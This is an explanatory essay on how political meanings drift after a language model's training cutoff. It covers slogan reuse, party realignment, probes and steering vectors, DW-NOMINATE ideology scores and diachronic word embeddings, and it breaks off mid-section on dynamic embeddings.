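# How language models represent political values when party meanings change after training

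## What does it mean for a political meaning to change after a model is trained?

A large language model is a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text by training on an enormous amount of writing. It also learns political associations, such as which words go with which party and what a conservative would probably write next. Researchers can find some of these associations in the numbers a model computes, and can alter those numbers to change what the model writes. But the training text stops at some date. After that, parties trade positions and new groups take up old slogans, while the associations in the model don't change.

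The slogan "My body, my choice" shows how a political meaning can change. It became common in the 1970s among feminists campaigning over abortion and other women's rights, according to Remembering Activism's *My Body, My Choice* (2020), and the US anti-vaccine movement took it up in the summer of 2019. KFF Health News' *‘My Body, My Choice’* describes the slogan as widespread on T-shirts and buttons at an April 2022 rally against covid-19 mandates in Los Angeles. The Democratic pollster Celinda Lake told the outlet that the phrase no longer polled well with Democrats because they now connected it with opposition to vaccines. Abortion-rights groups were moving to other slogans, such as "Bans Off Our Bodies".

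Now take a model whose training text ends in 2018. Nearly everything near the slogan in that text would concern abortion or women's rights. Given a speech that contains the phrase, the model would probably continue it with more of the same and treat the speaker as a liberal. At the 2022 rally that guess would often have been wrong. (This is an inference from how such models learn. Neither outlet tested a model.)

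### Three kinds of change

"Meaning drift" here means any change over time in what a political term refers to, what it implies, or what it signals about the speaker's side. It covers at least three kinds of change.

A word can acquire a new sense. In the slogan, "my choice" first referred to pregnancy and later to vaccination as well. The cognitive linguist Alyssa Wulf told KFF Health News that the word "choice" has come to evoke an isolated decision with no effect on the wider community. In her view, this makes people who refuse a vaccine look reasonable and people who seek an abortion look selfish. This is one linguist's reading and isn't based on word counts, though it could be checked with them.

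A position can also move from one party to another while its wording stays the same. Gallup has asked Americans for decades whether foreign trade is mainly an opportunity or mainly a threat. Under George W. Bush, Republicans viewed trade more favourably than Democrats did, until Republican support fell almost to the Democrats' level in 2008. Under Barack Obama, the two parties gave nearly identical answers. Gallup found that 72% of Democrats saw trade as an opportunity in 2022, compared with fewer than half of Republicans. In a January 2026 Pew Research Center survey, Democrats expected mostly negative effects from the Trump administration's tariffs, while Republicans' expectations were more mixed.

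In *Will the Democrats Become the Party of Free Trade?*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner anticipates "another partisan reversal on trade." But he also calls the Biden administration protectionist, so a party's voters and its governments can hold different positions. Political scientists call a lasting shift of this kind a realignment. The standard example of a large one is how the Democratic and Republican parties switched positions on civil rights.

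In the third kind of change, a value keeps its content, but holding it indicates something different about a person's politics. One example is the principle that even a racist has the right to speak in public. Chong, Citrin and Levy's *The Realignment of Political Tolerance in the United States* recounts that studies from the 1950s to the 1970s found broad support for First Amendment principles among community leaders and lawyers. Support then weakened as more people came to see racist slurs as an affront to equality. USC Dornsife's *Americans’ tolerance for hate speech and racist rhetoric is declining* reports that liberals became less tolerant of racist speech and conservatives slightly more tolerant, so that a once large gap almost vanished. In 1975, agreeing with the principle suggested that a person was liberal. The principle has not changed, but agreeing with it now gives little indication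 of a person's politics, whereas it would suggest that they were conservative if the two sides had swapped positions.

These kinds of change overlap. The slogan gained a new referent and new speakers at the same time, and where free trade belongs is debatable. The classification matters less than whether the change is visible in the text. When a phrase gains a new sense, the words around it change, so "choice" starts to appear next to "mandate" and "syringe". But a sentence praising free trade can be identical in 2006 and 2022, and then only the speaker's identity reveals the change.

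### Where the training text ends, and what is in it

The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains no text, or almost none. The cutoff dates that developers publish are less exact than they look. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026 for that model, but its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a web crawl that ran from about March 2013 to May 2026, plus some data from as late as 6 August 2026.

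Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a "training data cutoff" for each of the company's Claude models and an earlier "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists a training data cutoff of July 2025 and a reliable knowledge cutoff of January 2025. A gap like this is expected, because people keep writing about any given month for years after it ends.

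Asking a model for its training cutoff is not a reliable way to find the date. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark that estimates cutoffs independently, lists January 2025 as the developer's date for Claude Sonnet 4 and April 2024 as the model's own answer. The benchmark itself estimates two cutoffs, February 2023 and December 2024.

For political meaning, the years before the cutoff matter at least as much as the cutoff, because a crawler may download a page long after someone wrote it. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and checked which month's versions each model predicted best. The training data for one model, RedPajama, included a full copy of Wikipedia from 2023, but the model best predicted versions from mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its training data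 were versions from before 2023, mostly copies that web crawls had collected.

*Meaning and Understanding in the Mind of A Language Model*, an essay in Inference Magazine, gives a different impression. It argues that training treats all text alike, regardless of when it was written, and that recent text dominates because the web has grown so fast. Its author doubts that a model retains what "rights" meant to John Locke. Both accounts could be right about different material. Recent years may supply most of the text overall, while old versions outnumber new ones for a page that people keep editing. But the essay gives no counts, and the Wikipedia result is a reason not to assume that the newest usage dominates.

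The training text of a model with a 2023 cutoff includes nearly half a century of "My body, my choice" being used about abortion rights and about four years of it being used about vaccines, so the model has not swapped the old meaning for the new one. Nobody chose the proportions in which the training text mixes the two uses.

How well a language model predicts text depends partly on when its training text was written. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained small models on web text from one year at a time and tested each on the other years. Predictions got steadily worse as the gap between the years grew, and they worsened more on later text than on earlier text. The study used general web text, so the result does not separate political text from other text.

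Telling a model today's date is not a simple fix either. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and looked for the year at which the most likely next verb was no longer in the past tense. Across 13 models, that year fell on average within about ten months of the training cutoff. When the prompt stated a different current year, the models gave that year 94.6% of the time if asked for it directly, but the switch in verb tense moved to match in only 1.7% of cases. We can only guess whether party associations are as hard to shift as verb tense, but the possibility is reason enough to look inside the model instead of relying on its answers.

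### Activations, probes and steering vectors

A model processes text in a series of stages called layers. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer and one position in the text. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) examined Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model that has 32 layers and computes 4,096 such numbers at each position in each layer.

Suppose a tweet produces the activation h = (3, 1). A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

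score = w·h + b

With weights w = (0.5, −1) and constant b = −0.2, the score is 0.5 × 3 − 1 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.3. If positive scores stand for Republican, the probe labels this tweet Republican by a small margin. A second tweet with h = (1, 2) scores 0.5 − 2 − 0.2 = −1.7, which is clearly Democratic.

A probe's weights come from labelled examples. Tam used 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023, each labelled with its author's party. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, had models write in the voice of each of 552 politicians from the 116th Congress (2019–2021). They fitted probes to those politicians' DW-NOMINATE scores, which use recorded votes to place members of Congress on a liberal–conservative scale. They picked that Congress because it came before the September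 2022 cutoff of one of their model families. A probe therefore has its own date, that of its labels, as well as the model's cutoff date.

Steering uses the same geometry to change the model's output. While the model is writing, the researcher adds a chosen direction v, the steering vector, to the activation:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push. If the Democratic tweet's activation is (1, 2), v is (0.5, −1) and α is 2, the new activation is (1 + 1, 2 − 2) = (2, 0). Its probe score is 1 − 0 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is on the Republican side. The later layers then use (2, 0) as if the model had computed it unaided. When Tam did this at layer 18, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with a warning about taxes when pushed in one direction and with praise for universal coverage when pushed in the other. Neither formula contains a date, and the labels "Republican" and "Democratic"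 affect w and v only through the examples used to set them.

### Two ways to grade a probe

AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. If a probe gives two Republican tweets scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and two Democratic tweets 0.5 and −1.7, the Republican tweet scores higher in three of the four possible Republican–Democratic pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that negative examples usually rank above positive ones. If the two parties suddenly exchanged every association, a probe's AUC of 0.945 would drop to 0.055.

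F1 grades the labels themselves, after somebody has picked a threshold. It combines precision (the share of predicted Republicans who are Republican) with recall (the share of Republicans the probe catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With a threshold of zero, the probe above classifies three tweets as Republican, two of them correctly. Precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. When there are several classes, researchers often use macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class.

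AUC and F1 can lead to different conclusions about ageing. If all four scores rose by 2, as they might after a change in topic, the AUC would stay at 0.75 because the order would be the same. F1 would fall to 0.67 because the probe would classify everyone as a Republican.

Neither measure captures how the model answers a direct question. On the same tweets, Tam's probe reached an AUC of 0.945, while the model's direct answers named the right party 64.4% of the time. Tam takes this as a sign that the activations contain far more party information than the answers do, and adds that tweets with no partisan content do not lower AUC. The second point seems too generous. If a Republican tweet and a Democratic tweet are both about the weather, the probe ranks them at random, which lowers AUC as well as accuracy.

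### When the text changes, and when the right label changes

Write X for a text and Y for its correct label. The chance of meeting a given text with a given label splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) × P(X)

P(X) describes which texts appear, P(Y | X) describes which label a given text gets, and either factor can change.

Input shift is a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs. Suppose a probe fitted to tweets up to February 2023 is applied to a Republican's 2026 attack on a Democratic bill. The bill's name and sponsors are new, but the correct label is the same as it would have been in 2023. The probe may still fail, because unfamiliar text can produce activations unlike any in its training examples.

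Relation shift is a change in P(Y | X), meaning that the correct label for the same text has changed. "Foreign trade is an opportunity" leaned Republican for much of the Bush years. Based on Gallup's 2022 figures, in a sample with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, at least 59% of those who agreed with it would have been Democrats. Better coverage of new names and topics does not fix this problem, because the old examples now have the wrong labels, even if those labels were accurate when they were assigned.

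The machine-learning literature uses inconsistent names for changes in the inputs and changes in the relation between inputs and labels. *Frouros* (2022), a software library for detecting such changes, calls the first kind "data drift" and the second "concept drift", and allows the two to occur together. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) reserves "concept drift" for cases where the distribution of inputs, P(X), stays the same. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a survey of the field, applies the term to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, P(X, Y). A claim that a political classifier suffers from concept drift is therefore ambiguous without a definition. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) proposed "pure covariate drift" for cases where the inputs change but their relation to the labels doesn't. Such cases are probably rare in politics,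 because new issues tend to arrive together with new alliances.

The type of shift also depends on how much X includes. KFF Health News printed photographs of two protesters whose signs both read "My body, my choice", one at a protest against covid restrictions and one at an abortion-rights rally. If X is the slogan alone, this is relation shift, because the correct label used to be fairly safe to infer and is now uncertain. If X also includes the crossed-out syringe on the covid protester's sign, the ambiguity disappears and the change is mostly input shift, because that combination of words and images was rare before 2019.

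For any model with a fixed cutoff, we can ask what it has stored about political sides and from which years. We can also ask whether probes and steering vectors fitted to its activations still measure and produce the values they are labeled with. A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the other. A model from 2026 may represent both uses of the slogan, while a probe fitted with labels from 2016 still scores it as liberal because the probe's weights stay fixed after fitting. Nor can new labels make a probe recover a distinction that a model from 2018 could not have learned from its training text.

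## How have issues changed sides between parties, and can ideology scores record it?

At the beginning of the 20th century, the Republicans were still "Lincoln's party" and had closer ties to African Americans than the Democrats did. By the end of the century, Democrats were calling for government action against racial inequality, and Republicans were more likely to oppose it. Political scientists agree that the parties swapped positions but disagree about when, and about who moved first, largely because they use different records of politicians' behaviour. Researchers who fit probes take their labels from the same kind of records.

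### Who moved first on civil rights?

*A Dynamic Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for the Partisan Realignment* (Xiang and Shiraito, 2020) describes the two main accounts of how the parties changed sides on civil rights. In the older one, which the paper traces to a 1989 book by Edward Carmines and James Stimson, party leaders in Washington changed their parties' positions abruptly in the 1960s. Local Democrats in the North already had a reason to support civil rights, since Black voters were becoming more important there, but the federal system kept them from committing to a national programme. Then, in the 1964 presidential election, the Democrat Lyndon Johnson and the Republican Barry Goldwater took sharply opposed positions, and local activists followed their leaders.

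Eric Schickler's book *Racial Realignment* (2016) traces the parties' realignment on civil rights to the 1930s, and to rank-and-file Democrats rather than national leaders. Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal brought northern Democrats into a coalition with African Americans, urban liberals and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of unions. Economic interests held the coalition together, and at first it had little to do with civil rights. As these allies pressed harder for civil rights, rank-and-file northern Democrats went along with them. The national leaders were the last to accept this change because they wanted to keep northern and southern Democrats together. Meanwhile, Republicans became divided because demand for civil rights was fading in some of their constituencies.

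As early as the 1940s, northern Democrats in the House were signing discharge petitions for civil rights bills at substantially higher rates than northern Republicans. Members can sign these petitions to force a blocked bill onto the floor, but doing so was risky because it defied the authority of the House Rules Committee. Schickler counted the petitions as well as recorded votes, which lagged them by about two decades on this issue. Before the 1960s, northern Democrats were only slightly more likely than northern Republicans to vote for civil rights, so the votes alone seem to support the older account. But few civil rights bills came to a vote, because senior southern Democrats dominated the committee and blocked most of them.

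Xiang and Shiraito reanalysed Schickler's House data for 1933 to 1973, combining votes, petitions, floor speeches and bill sponsorships. They treated each party in each state as one unit and grouped units that behaved alike. In each new period, a state party either stays in its group, with a probability the model estimates, or is assigned again, with larger groups more likely to be chosen. The number of groups isn't fixed in advance. The model can detect a sudden break, a slow drift or several separate jumps without assuming any of these patterns beforehand.

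They found gradual change with two fast periods, one around the 1948 election and one during the civil rights movement. In the North, the two parties diverged quickly in the 1940s, as Schickler argued. In the South, the Democrats and Republicans of each state tended to take similar positions from the 1950s until the national leaders' shift around 1965 suddenly broke that pattern. So the older account still seems to describe the South fairly well. However, the data treat an absent member like one who voted no and count only speeches in favour of civil rights, so they don't always distinguish indifference from hostility.

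### Faster changes

The civil rights swap took roughly from 1932 to 1965. The reversal on trade in Gallup's surveys took less than two decades.

Party positions on Social Security changed even faster, although Republicans joined Democrats instead of trading places with them. In 1935, a majority of House Republicans backed an attempt to strike the pension system from the Social Security bill, according to Bateman, Clinton and Lapinski in *A House Divided?*. Four years later, the House passed a substantial expansion of the pensions by 361 votes to 2, and in 1950 only three members voted against another large expansion. This agreement later weakened, and the average vote margin on Social Security fell from a peak of 91% in the 1960s to 62% between 1980 and 2004.

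A shock can change politicians' positions within a single election cycle. *Parsing Party Polarization in Congress* (Moskowitz, Rogowski and Snyder, 2022) used a survey that Project Vote Smart sends to candidates every even-numbered year. In 1996, 1998 and 2000, 21% of candidates wanted more spending on defence intelligence. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, over 70% did in each of the next three surveys. Of 139 candidates whose 2000 and 2002 answers the study compared, 69 switched to supporting an increase and three switched the other way. Support for withdrawing US troops from Iraq rose from 31% to 59% between 2004 and 2006.

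These survey figures show how quickly an old answer can become a poor guide to a politician's current position. They don't show the parties exchanging sides, because they combine candidates from both. The level of spending also changed between surveys, so a candidate who wanted to "increase" it was starting from a different baseline each time.

### How DW-NOMINATE turns votes into positions

Researchers usually compare politicians across decades using scores calculated from recorded votes. *A Spatial Model for Legislative Roll Call Analysis* (Poole and Rosenthal, 1983) described an early, one-dimensional version of the method. DW-NOMINATE is a later method in the same family.

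Each legislator has an ideal point, meaning the position on a line that they like best. Each vote has two positions on the same line, one for the outcome if the motion passes and one for the outcome if it fails. Legislators tend to vote for whichever outcome is closer to them, but not always. In one dimension, Everson, Valelly and colleagues (2016), in *NOMINATE and American Political Development*, give a formula equivalent to this:

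P(yes) = Φ(β·exp(−d_yes²/2) − β·exp(−d_no²/2))

Here d_yes and d_no are the legislator's distances from the two outcomes, with the dimension's weight set to 1. The constant β controls how strongly distance affects the vote. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability and zero into 0.5.

If β = 5 and a bill's "yes" outcome is at 0.3 and its "no" outcome is at 0.7, a legislator at −0.5 is 0.8 from the "yes" outcome and 1.2 from the "no" outcome. The formula gives that legislator an 88% chance of voting yes. The chance is 50% for a legislator at 0.5, halfway between the outcomes, and 23% for one at 0.9.

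A second bill has outcomes at −0.3 (yes) and −0.1 (no), so its halfway point is −0.2. Everson and colleagues use the two bills to place three legislators. The first votes yes on both, which suggests a position to the left of −0.2. The second votes yes on the first bill and no on the second, which suggests a position between −0.2 and 0.5. The third votes no on both and is probably to the right of 0.5. Two votes don't show how far left the first legislator is or how far right the third is, and their estimates run almost to −1 and 1. DW-NOMINATE limits its scores partly for this reason.

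Nobody knows the bills' positions either, so the computer has to estimate them together with the legislators' positions, looking for the combination that makes the votes actually cast as probable as possible. It keeps the legislators' positions fixed while it adjusts the bills', then keeps the bills' positions fixed while it adjusts the legislators', then adjusts constants such as β. It repeats this cycle until the estimates settle.

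These ideology scores use only a table of yes and no votes. The table doesn't include the text of any bill or label either side as liberal. Researchers add that interpretation afterwards by looking at where each legislator ended up. Bateman and colleagues write that the dimensions reflect "conflict rather than content".

The method also leaves out any vote in which the minority is smaller than 2.5%, such as the 361–2 vote on Social Security, where the minority was 0.6%. Votes on an issue can therefore drop out of the data when the parties come to agree on it.

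Everson and colleagues report that one dimension correctly accounts for about 83% of individual votes over US history and two dimensions for about 85%. A third adds almost nothing. For comparison, always guessing the more popular side would be right more than half of the time. *About the project*, from Voteview, which publishes the scores, describes the first dimension as liberal versus conservative through most of American history and the second as picking up differences within the parties over issues such as slavery, currency and civil rights.

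### How the scores connect different decades

A senator from 1950 and a senator from 2010 never voted on the same bill, so comparing them requires other members whose service connects the two periods. If a member serves in two successive Congresses and we assume her position hasn't changed, her score puts both Congresses on the same scale, and everyone else in either Congress gets a position relative to hers. Each pair of successive Congresses shares hundreds of such members, so these links can connect Congresses many decades apart. But each link depends on an assumption about how much members' positions change, and different versions of the score use different assumptions.

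| Version | What a member's position can do over a career |
|---|---|
| W-NOMINATE | Covers one Congress at a time, with no direct comparison between Congresses |
| DW-NOMINATE, linear version | Moves in a straight line, by the same amount from each Congress to the next |
| Common Space | Stays fixed, with the House and Senate on one scale |
| Nokken–Poole | Takes a new value in every Congress, while the bills stay where a fixed-position model put them |
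| Voteview's current main score | Stays fixed |

Voteview's *Description of NOMINATE Data* (2004) explains the straight-line rule and advises against comparisons outside the stable two-party periods of American history. The original D-NOMINATE could fit a line only for members who had served in at least three Congresses. For Common Space scores, Voteview used 650 people who had served in both chambers to link the two chambers' scores.

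The "D" in DW-NOMINATE stands for "dynamic", but Voteview's main estimates, the ones most people now download, assume that each member of Congress holds one position for a whole career (*Member Ideology Data*, 2021). Members who switch parties can receive a new identifier and so a second score. Voteview's *One Congress at a Time DW-NOMINATE (Nokken-Poole)* (2015) describes the most flexible version, in which each member has a new estimate in each Congress.

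Even a model that lets a member's position change along a straight line over time can miss real movement. If a member's true position goes from 0 to 0.4 and back to 0 over three Congresses, the best-fitting straight line is flat, at about 0.13, and the change disappears. *Substance and Change in Congressional Ideology* (Caughey and Schickler, 2016) shows that this matters for southern Democrats in the New Deal era, whose positions changed fast and not always in one direction. Southern senators moved to the right between 1943 and 1947, mostly because sitting members changed their positions rather than because new members replaced them. For this period, Caughey and Schickler prefer a model that lets each member's position drift from one term to the next.

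### A swap that leaves every score unchanged

In a hypothetical chamber, every member of Party A scores −0.5 and every member of Party B scores 0.5. In the first Congress, Party B supports a bill to cut tariffs and Party A opposes it. The model might put the "yes" outcome at 0.3 and the "no" outcome at −0.3. With β = 5, each member of Party B then has a 90% chance of voting yes, and each member of Party A has a 10% chance.

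Ten years later the same bill comes back, word for word. This time Party A supports it and Party B opposes it.

| | Score | Chance of yes, first vote | Chance of yes, second vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | −0.5 | 10% | 90% |
| Party B | 0.5 | 90% | 10% |

To fit the second vote exactly as well as the first, the model only has to swap the two outcomes, putting "yes" at −0.3 and "no" at 0.3. Every member keeps the same score, so the gap between the parties is still 1.0.

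The model could fit the votes on this bill equally well by moving the members and leaving the bill where it was. But the members also vote on taxes, hospitals and other subjects. If the parties still divide on those as they used to, moving the members would worsen the fit on all of them, so the model moves the bill instead. If the parties exchanged every position they held, the model could flip every bill and leave the members where they were. Only someone who knew that the two tariff bills were identical could then detect the exchange.

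Nokken–Poole scores don't solve this problem. They re-estimate members' positions but keep the bill positions from the fixed-position model, which in the example has already reversed the bill's position.

A swap is easier to see in ideology scores while it is incomplete. In the middle of the 20th century, many southern Democrats voted with their party on economic questions and against it on civil rights, so one dimension couldn't describe them well. Everson and colleagues illustrate this with the scores of Mississippi's House Democrats in the 74th Congress (1935–1937). On the first dimension, they were less liberal than their colleagues from Massachusetts but still recognizably Democrats. On the second dimension, which then reflected race relations, John Rankin of Mississippi had the most conservative score possible, +1. Once most members within each party agree on the issue again, it can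 return to the first dimension with the parties' sides reversed.

Ideology scores can also miss a shift that all legislators share. Caughey and Schickler point out that if no legislator retired and all of them moved right by the same amount, neither DW-NOMINATE nor their own more flexible model would detect any change. If only a large bloc moved, the model would understate its movement and make members who had not moved appear to move.

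### Testing the scores against history

Caughey and Schickler checked NOMINATE scores for the 1920s against what politicians of the time meant by "progressive". The Conference for Progressive Political Action, an alliance of reformers and unions, had selected votes for judging members of Congress. Caughey and Schickler used 75 of these votes, from three Congresses, to build a separate progressive score. The first NOMINATE dimension explained 64% of the variance in this score, and both dimensions together explained 76%. Within the parties, the two dimensions explained 69% of the variance among Republicans but only 36% among Democrats.

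John Nance Garner, a leading House Democrat and later Speaker, stood well to the right of his party's progressives on taxes and had supported the 1921 tax plan of Andrew Mellon, the Republican Treasury secretary. Yet his DW-NOMINATE score in the mid-1920s put him at the far left of the Democrats, beyond well-known liberals such as Adolph Sabath of Chicago. The most likely reason is that he reliably voted against Republicans, which the first dimension scores the same way as being left-wing. For Democrats, the first dimension is a poor substitute for the alternative score, which applied a standard from the time, though one slanted by what a single organisation chose to count as progressive.

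Bateman and colleagues asked how later members of Congress would have voted on old bills if their scores were taken literally. They used two House votes that had divided the parties along the first dimension, one on barring the army from keeping the peace at polling places in 1877 and one on the 1922 anti-lynching bill. The scores imply that recent Democrats would have kept the army away from the polls and opposed the anti-lynching bill. They also lead to the implausible conclusion that Alexander Stephens, once vice president of the Confederacy, would have been more willing than the civil rights leader John Lewis to let soldiers protect Black voters. Both men were Democratic congressmen from Georgia.

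A scale built only from civil rights votes shows the swap that general scores miss. When Bateman and colleagues fitted one to House votes since 1877, Republicans began on the liberal side and moved right, while Democrats moved the other way. But the results still suggested that Republicans in 2009 were as conservative on race as southern Democrats had been just after Reconstruction.

They traced this to how laws build on one another. Suppose the existing law sits at 0.6 and Congress passes a bill at 0.4, so the halfway point of that vote is 0.5. If the next bill is at 0, the choice is between 0 and 0.4, and the halfway point moves left to 0.2. Voting rights law developed roughly like this from 1957 through the Voting Rights Act of 1965 and its later renewals, so the halfway points should have moved left or, after 1982, stayed about the same. The estimates moved right instead, as if policy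 had been more conservative in 2006 than in 1957.

The 2006 renewal passed the House by 390 to 33. If everything else on the scale is held fixed, the vote's halfway point must be far to the right, because only 33 members can be beyond it. In the model, broad acceptance of the law therefore counts as evidence that the bill was undemanding.

Bateman and colleagues corrected for this by adding votes that nobody had cast. They assumed, for example, that a member who voted for the 1965 act would also have voted for the weaker 1957 act, and that a member who opposed the 1957 act would also have opposed the 1965 act. Where members had voted on several linked bills, their votes contradicted these assumptions in 358 of 4,166 instances, or about 9%. With the added votes, the party medians were about −0.5 and 0.75 in 1877, and about −0.5 and 0 in 2009. The gap had shrunk to 40% of its original size,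 and all of it lay in what had once been the liberal half of the scale.

I trust the direction of this result more than the 40% figure. The added votes depend on historical judgement about which laws are stronger, and the assumption that a supporter of the 2006 renewal would have supported the original act helps to push recent Republicans left. A referee pointed out that adding votes should also exaggerate polarisation, which works against the finding. Few civil rights votes were available from the early 20th century and the New Deal.

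For the years 1996 to 2008, Moskowitz and colleagues held the agenda constant more directly. Their main analysis used only the survey questions that candidates had answered in all seven election years. They scored each candidate separately for each year, so a score could change only if the candidate's answers changed. Across 611 pairs of surveys from successive elections, the average score changed by 0.004 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Republicans moved right by an average of 0.008, while the average change for Democrats rounded to 0.000.

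The parties still grew apart, mostly on social issues. Almost all of the divergence came from more extreme newcomers, mainly Republicans, replacing relatively moderate members. Under the linear DW-NOMINATE scores, however, about half of the recent rise in polarisation came from sitting members becoming more extreme. Under a fixed-position score, none of it would come from sitting members, because the score holds each member's position constant.

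The sample consisted of candidates who chose to answer at least twice, and it included about 28% of the House members who served in that period. But the gap between the parties' DW-NOMINATE scores grew by nearly the same amount in this group as in the whole House, about 0.15. I find the study convincing on who drove polarisation in those years. It is weaker evidence about realignment, since it covers only twelve years, during which the parties didn't exchange any major issue. The answers on intelligence spending also showed that identically worded questions can differ in meaning.

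### The case for the scores

McCarty (2016), in *In Defense of DW-NOMINATE*, accepts that many of the criticisms are valid but argues that people often overstate their practical importance. He thinks careful use of DW-NOMINATE or closely related measures can deal with almost all of them, while the proposed replacements are either impractical for most historians or leave the underlying problem in place. For example, anyone using the more flexible model that Caughey and Schickler favour has to choose how far a legislator's position can move between terms. That choice can't be determined from the votes, and McCarty complains that Caughey and Schickler didn't report the value they used.

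He also rejects the idea that the scores measure only party loyalty. On a set of proposals from a Republican administration, the scores explained significant differences among Republicans.

One remedy that McCarty uses is to combine the two dimensions in the proportions that a particular vote calls for:

projected score = (d₁x₁ + w·d₂x₂) / √(d₁² + w²d₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the legislator's two scores, d₁ and d₂ are the signed distances between the vote's two outcomes on each dimension, and w is the weight of the second dimension. Suppose a civil rights vote in the 1940s, invented for this example, had d₁ = 0.2, d₂ = 0.9 and w = 0.4. A northern Democrat at (−0.3, −0.3) would get a projected score of −0.41 and a southern Democrat at (−0.3, 0.8) would get 0.55, even though their scores on the first dimension are identical.

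This works well while an issue divides a party. It can't fix the comparison between Lewis and Stephens, because the votes of 1877 and 1922 divided members almost entirely along the first dimension. Projecting Lewis onto those votes produces roughly his first score again, which is on the wrong side.

The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Moskowitz and colleagues quote an earlier chapter in which McCarty himself warns that being liberal meant something different in 1939 than in 2009. Hardly any of the criticism applies to members who vote on the same bills in the same years. Kim, Evans and Schein's probes avoid most of the problem because their labels come from a single Congress. But career-long scores reintroduce some of it, since a veteran's score also reflects votes from decades earlier. Voteview also notes that adding a new Congress to the data slightly shifts recent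 members' scores, including those for past years.

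## What do word vectors from different periods show about changing political meanings?

Diachronic embeddings are built only from text, whereas DW-NOMINATE uses only votes. A researcher splits a collection of text by date, fits a set of word vectors to each period, and measures how far the vector for a word such as "equality" has moved between periods. The method rests on an old idea in linguistics, which J. R. Firth put as "You shall know a word by the company it keeps".

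A word embedding is a vector, typically a list of 100 to 500 numbers, that represents one word. Word2vec, a popular program for producing embeddings, starts with random numbers. It then adjusts them so that each word's vector gets better at predicting the words within a few places of it. Words that keep similar company end up with vectors that point in similar directions. Researchers usually measure this with cosine similarity:

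cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A word's "neighbours" are the words whose vectors are most similar to its own.

### Lining up two periods

Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, fitted a separate set of word vectors to each decade of several large collections, including Google Books from 1800 to 1999. A word's vectors from different decades are not directly comparable, because each set has an arbitrary rotation. The predictions depend only on the vectors' positions relative to one another, so rotating the whole set would leave the predictions unchanged.

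Suppose two periods produce these two-dimensional vectors:

| Word | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 1 after a quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| tax | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| school | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| choice | (0.8, 0.6) | (−1, 0) | (−0.6, 0.8) |

"Tax" and "school" are at right angles to each other in both periods, so their relationship hasn't changed. Yet before any rotation, each word has a cosine similarity of 0 with its own earlier vector, as if its meaning had changed completely. Rotating the period 1 vectors by a quarter turn, which sends each point (x, y) to (−y, x), puts both words exactly where they are in period 2. After the same rotation, "choice" has a similarity of only 0.6 with its earlier vector. It now points the same way as "school", as it might after years of debate about school choice.

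Hamilton and colleagues find the turn with a method called orthogonal Procrustes:

R = the Q that minimises ‖Q·W(t) − W(t+1)‖, subject to QᵀQ = I

W(t) is a table whose columns are the word vectors from period t. The double bars stand for the square root of the summed squared differences between the two tables. The condition QᵀQ = I allows rotations and reflections but no stretching, so similarities between words within a period don't change.

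Applied to just these three words, the formula would give a rotation of about 107° instead of a quarter turn, because it fits "choice" along with the other two. "Choice" would then seem to have moved less than it did (a similarity of 0.81), and the other two would seem to have moved slightly (0.96). This distortion is small with thousands of words that mostly stay put. But the alignment always removes any rotation that the whole vocabulary shares, much as ideology scores don't show a shift that all legislators make together.

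Hamilton and colleagues tested the method on 28 documented shifts in meaning, such as "gay" moving away from "happy" and towards "homosexual". Word2vec got the direction right every time on Google Books, and 87.5% of the time on a much smaller collection of American English. They also looked for the words that moved most in English fiction between the 1900s and the 1990s. Seven of word2vec's top ten were genuine changes, but "romance" was on the list only because some books carried advertisements on their covers.

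Two of the shifts discovered in other languages were political. The French *asile* moved from words for hospitals and infirmaries towards words for asylum seekers and visas. The German *Widerstand* was near words for volts and electric current, and later gained neighbours related to opposition to the Nazis.

### Letting each vector take small steps

Separate fits need plenty of text in every period. Rudolph and Blei (2017), in *Dynamic Bernoulli Embeddings for Language Evolution*, fit all the periods together instead. Each word has one vector per period, ρ(t), and the model assumes that it starts from the previous one and takes a small random step:

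ρ(t) ~ Normal(ρ(t−1), I/λ)

The fitting procedure subtracts a penalty of (λ/2)‖ρ(t) − ρ(t−1)‖² for each step between periods, so a vector moves only if doing so improves the fit to the text by more than the penalty. A larger λ makes the steps smaller. A second set of vectors, which represents words when they serve as context for other words, stays the same in every period. All periods therefore share one set of coordinates, and the vectors don't need to be rotated into alignment afterwards.

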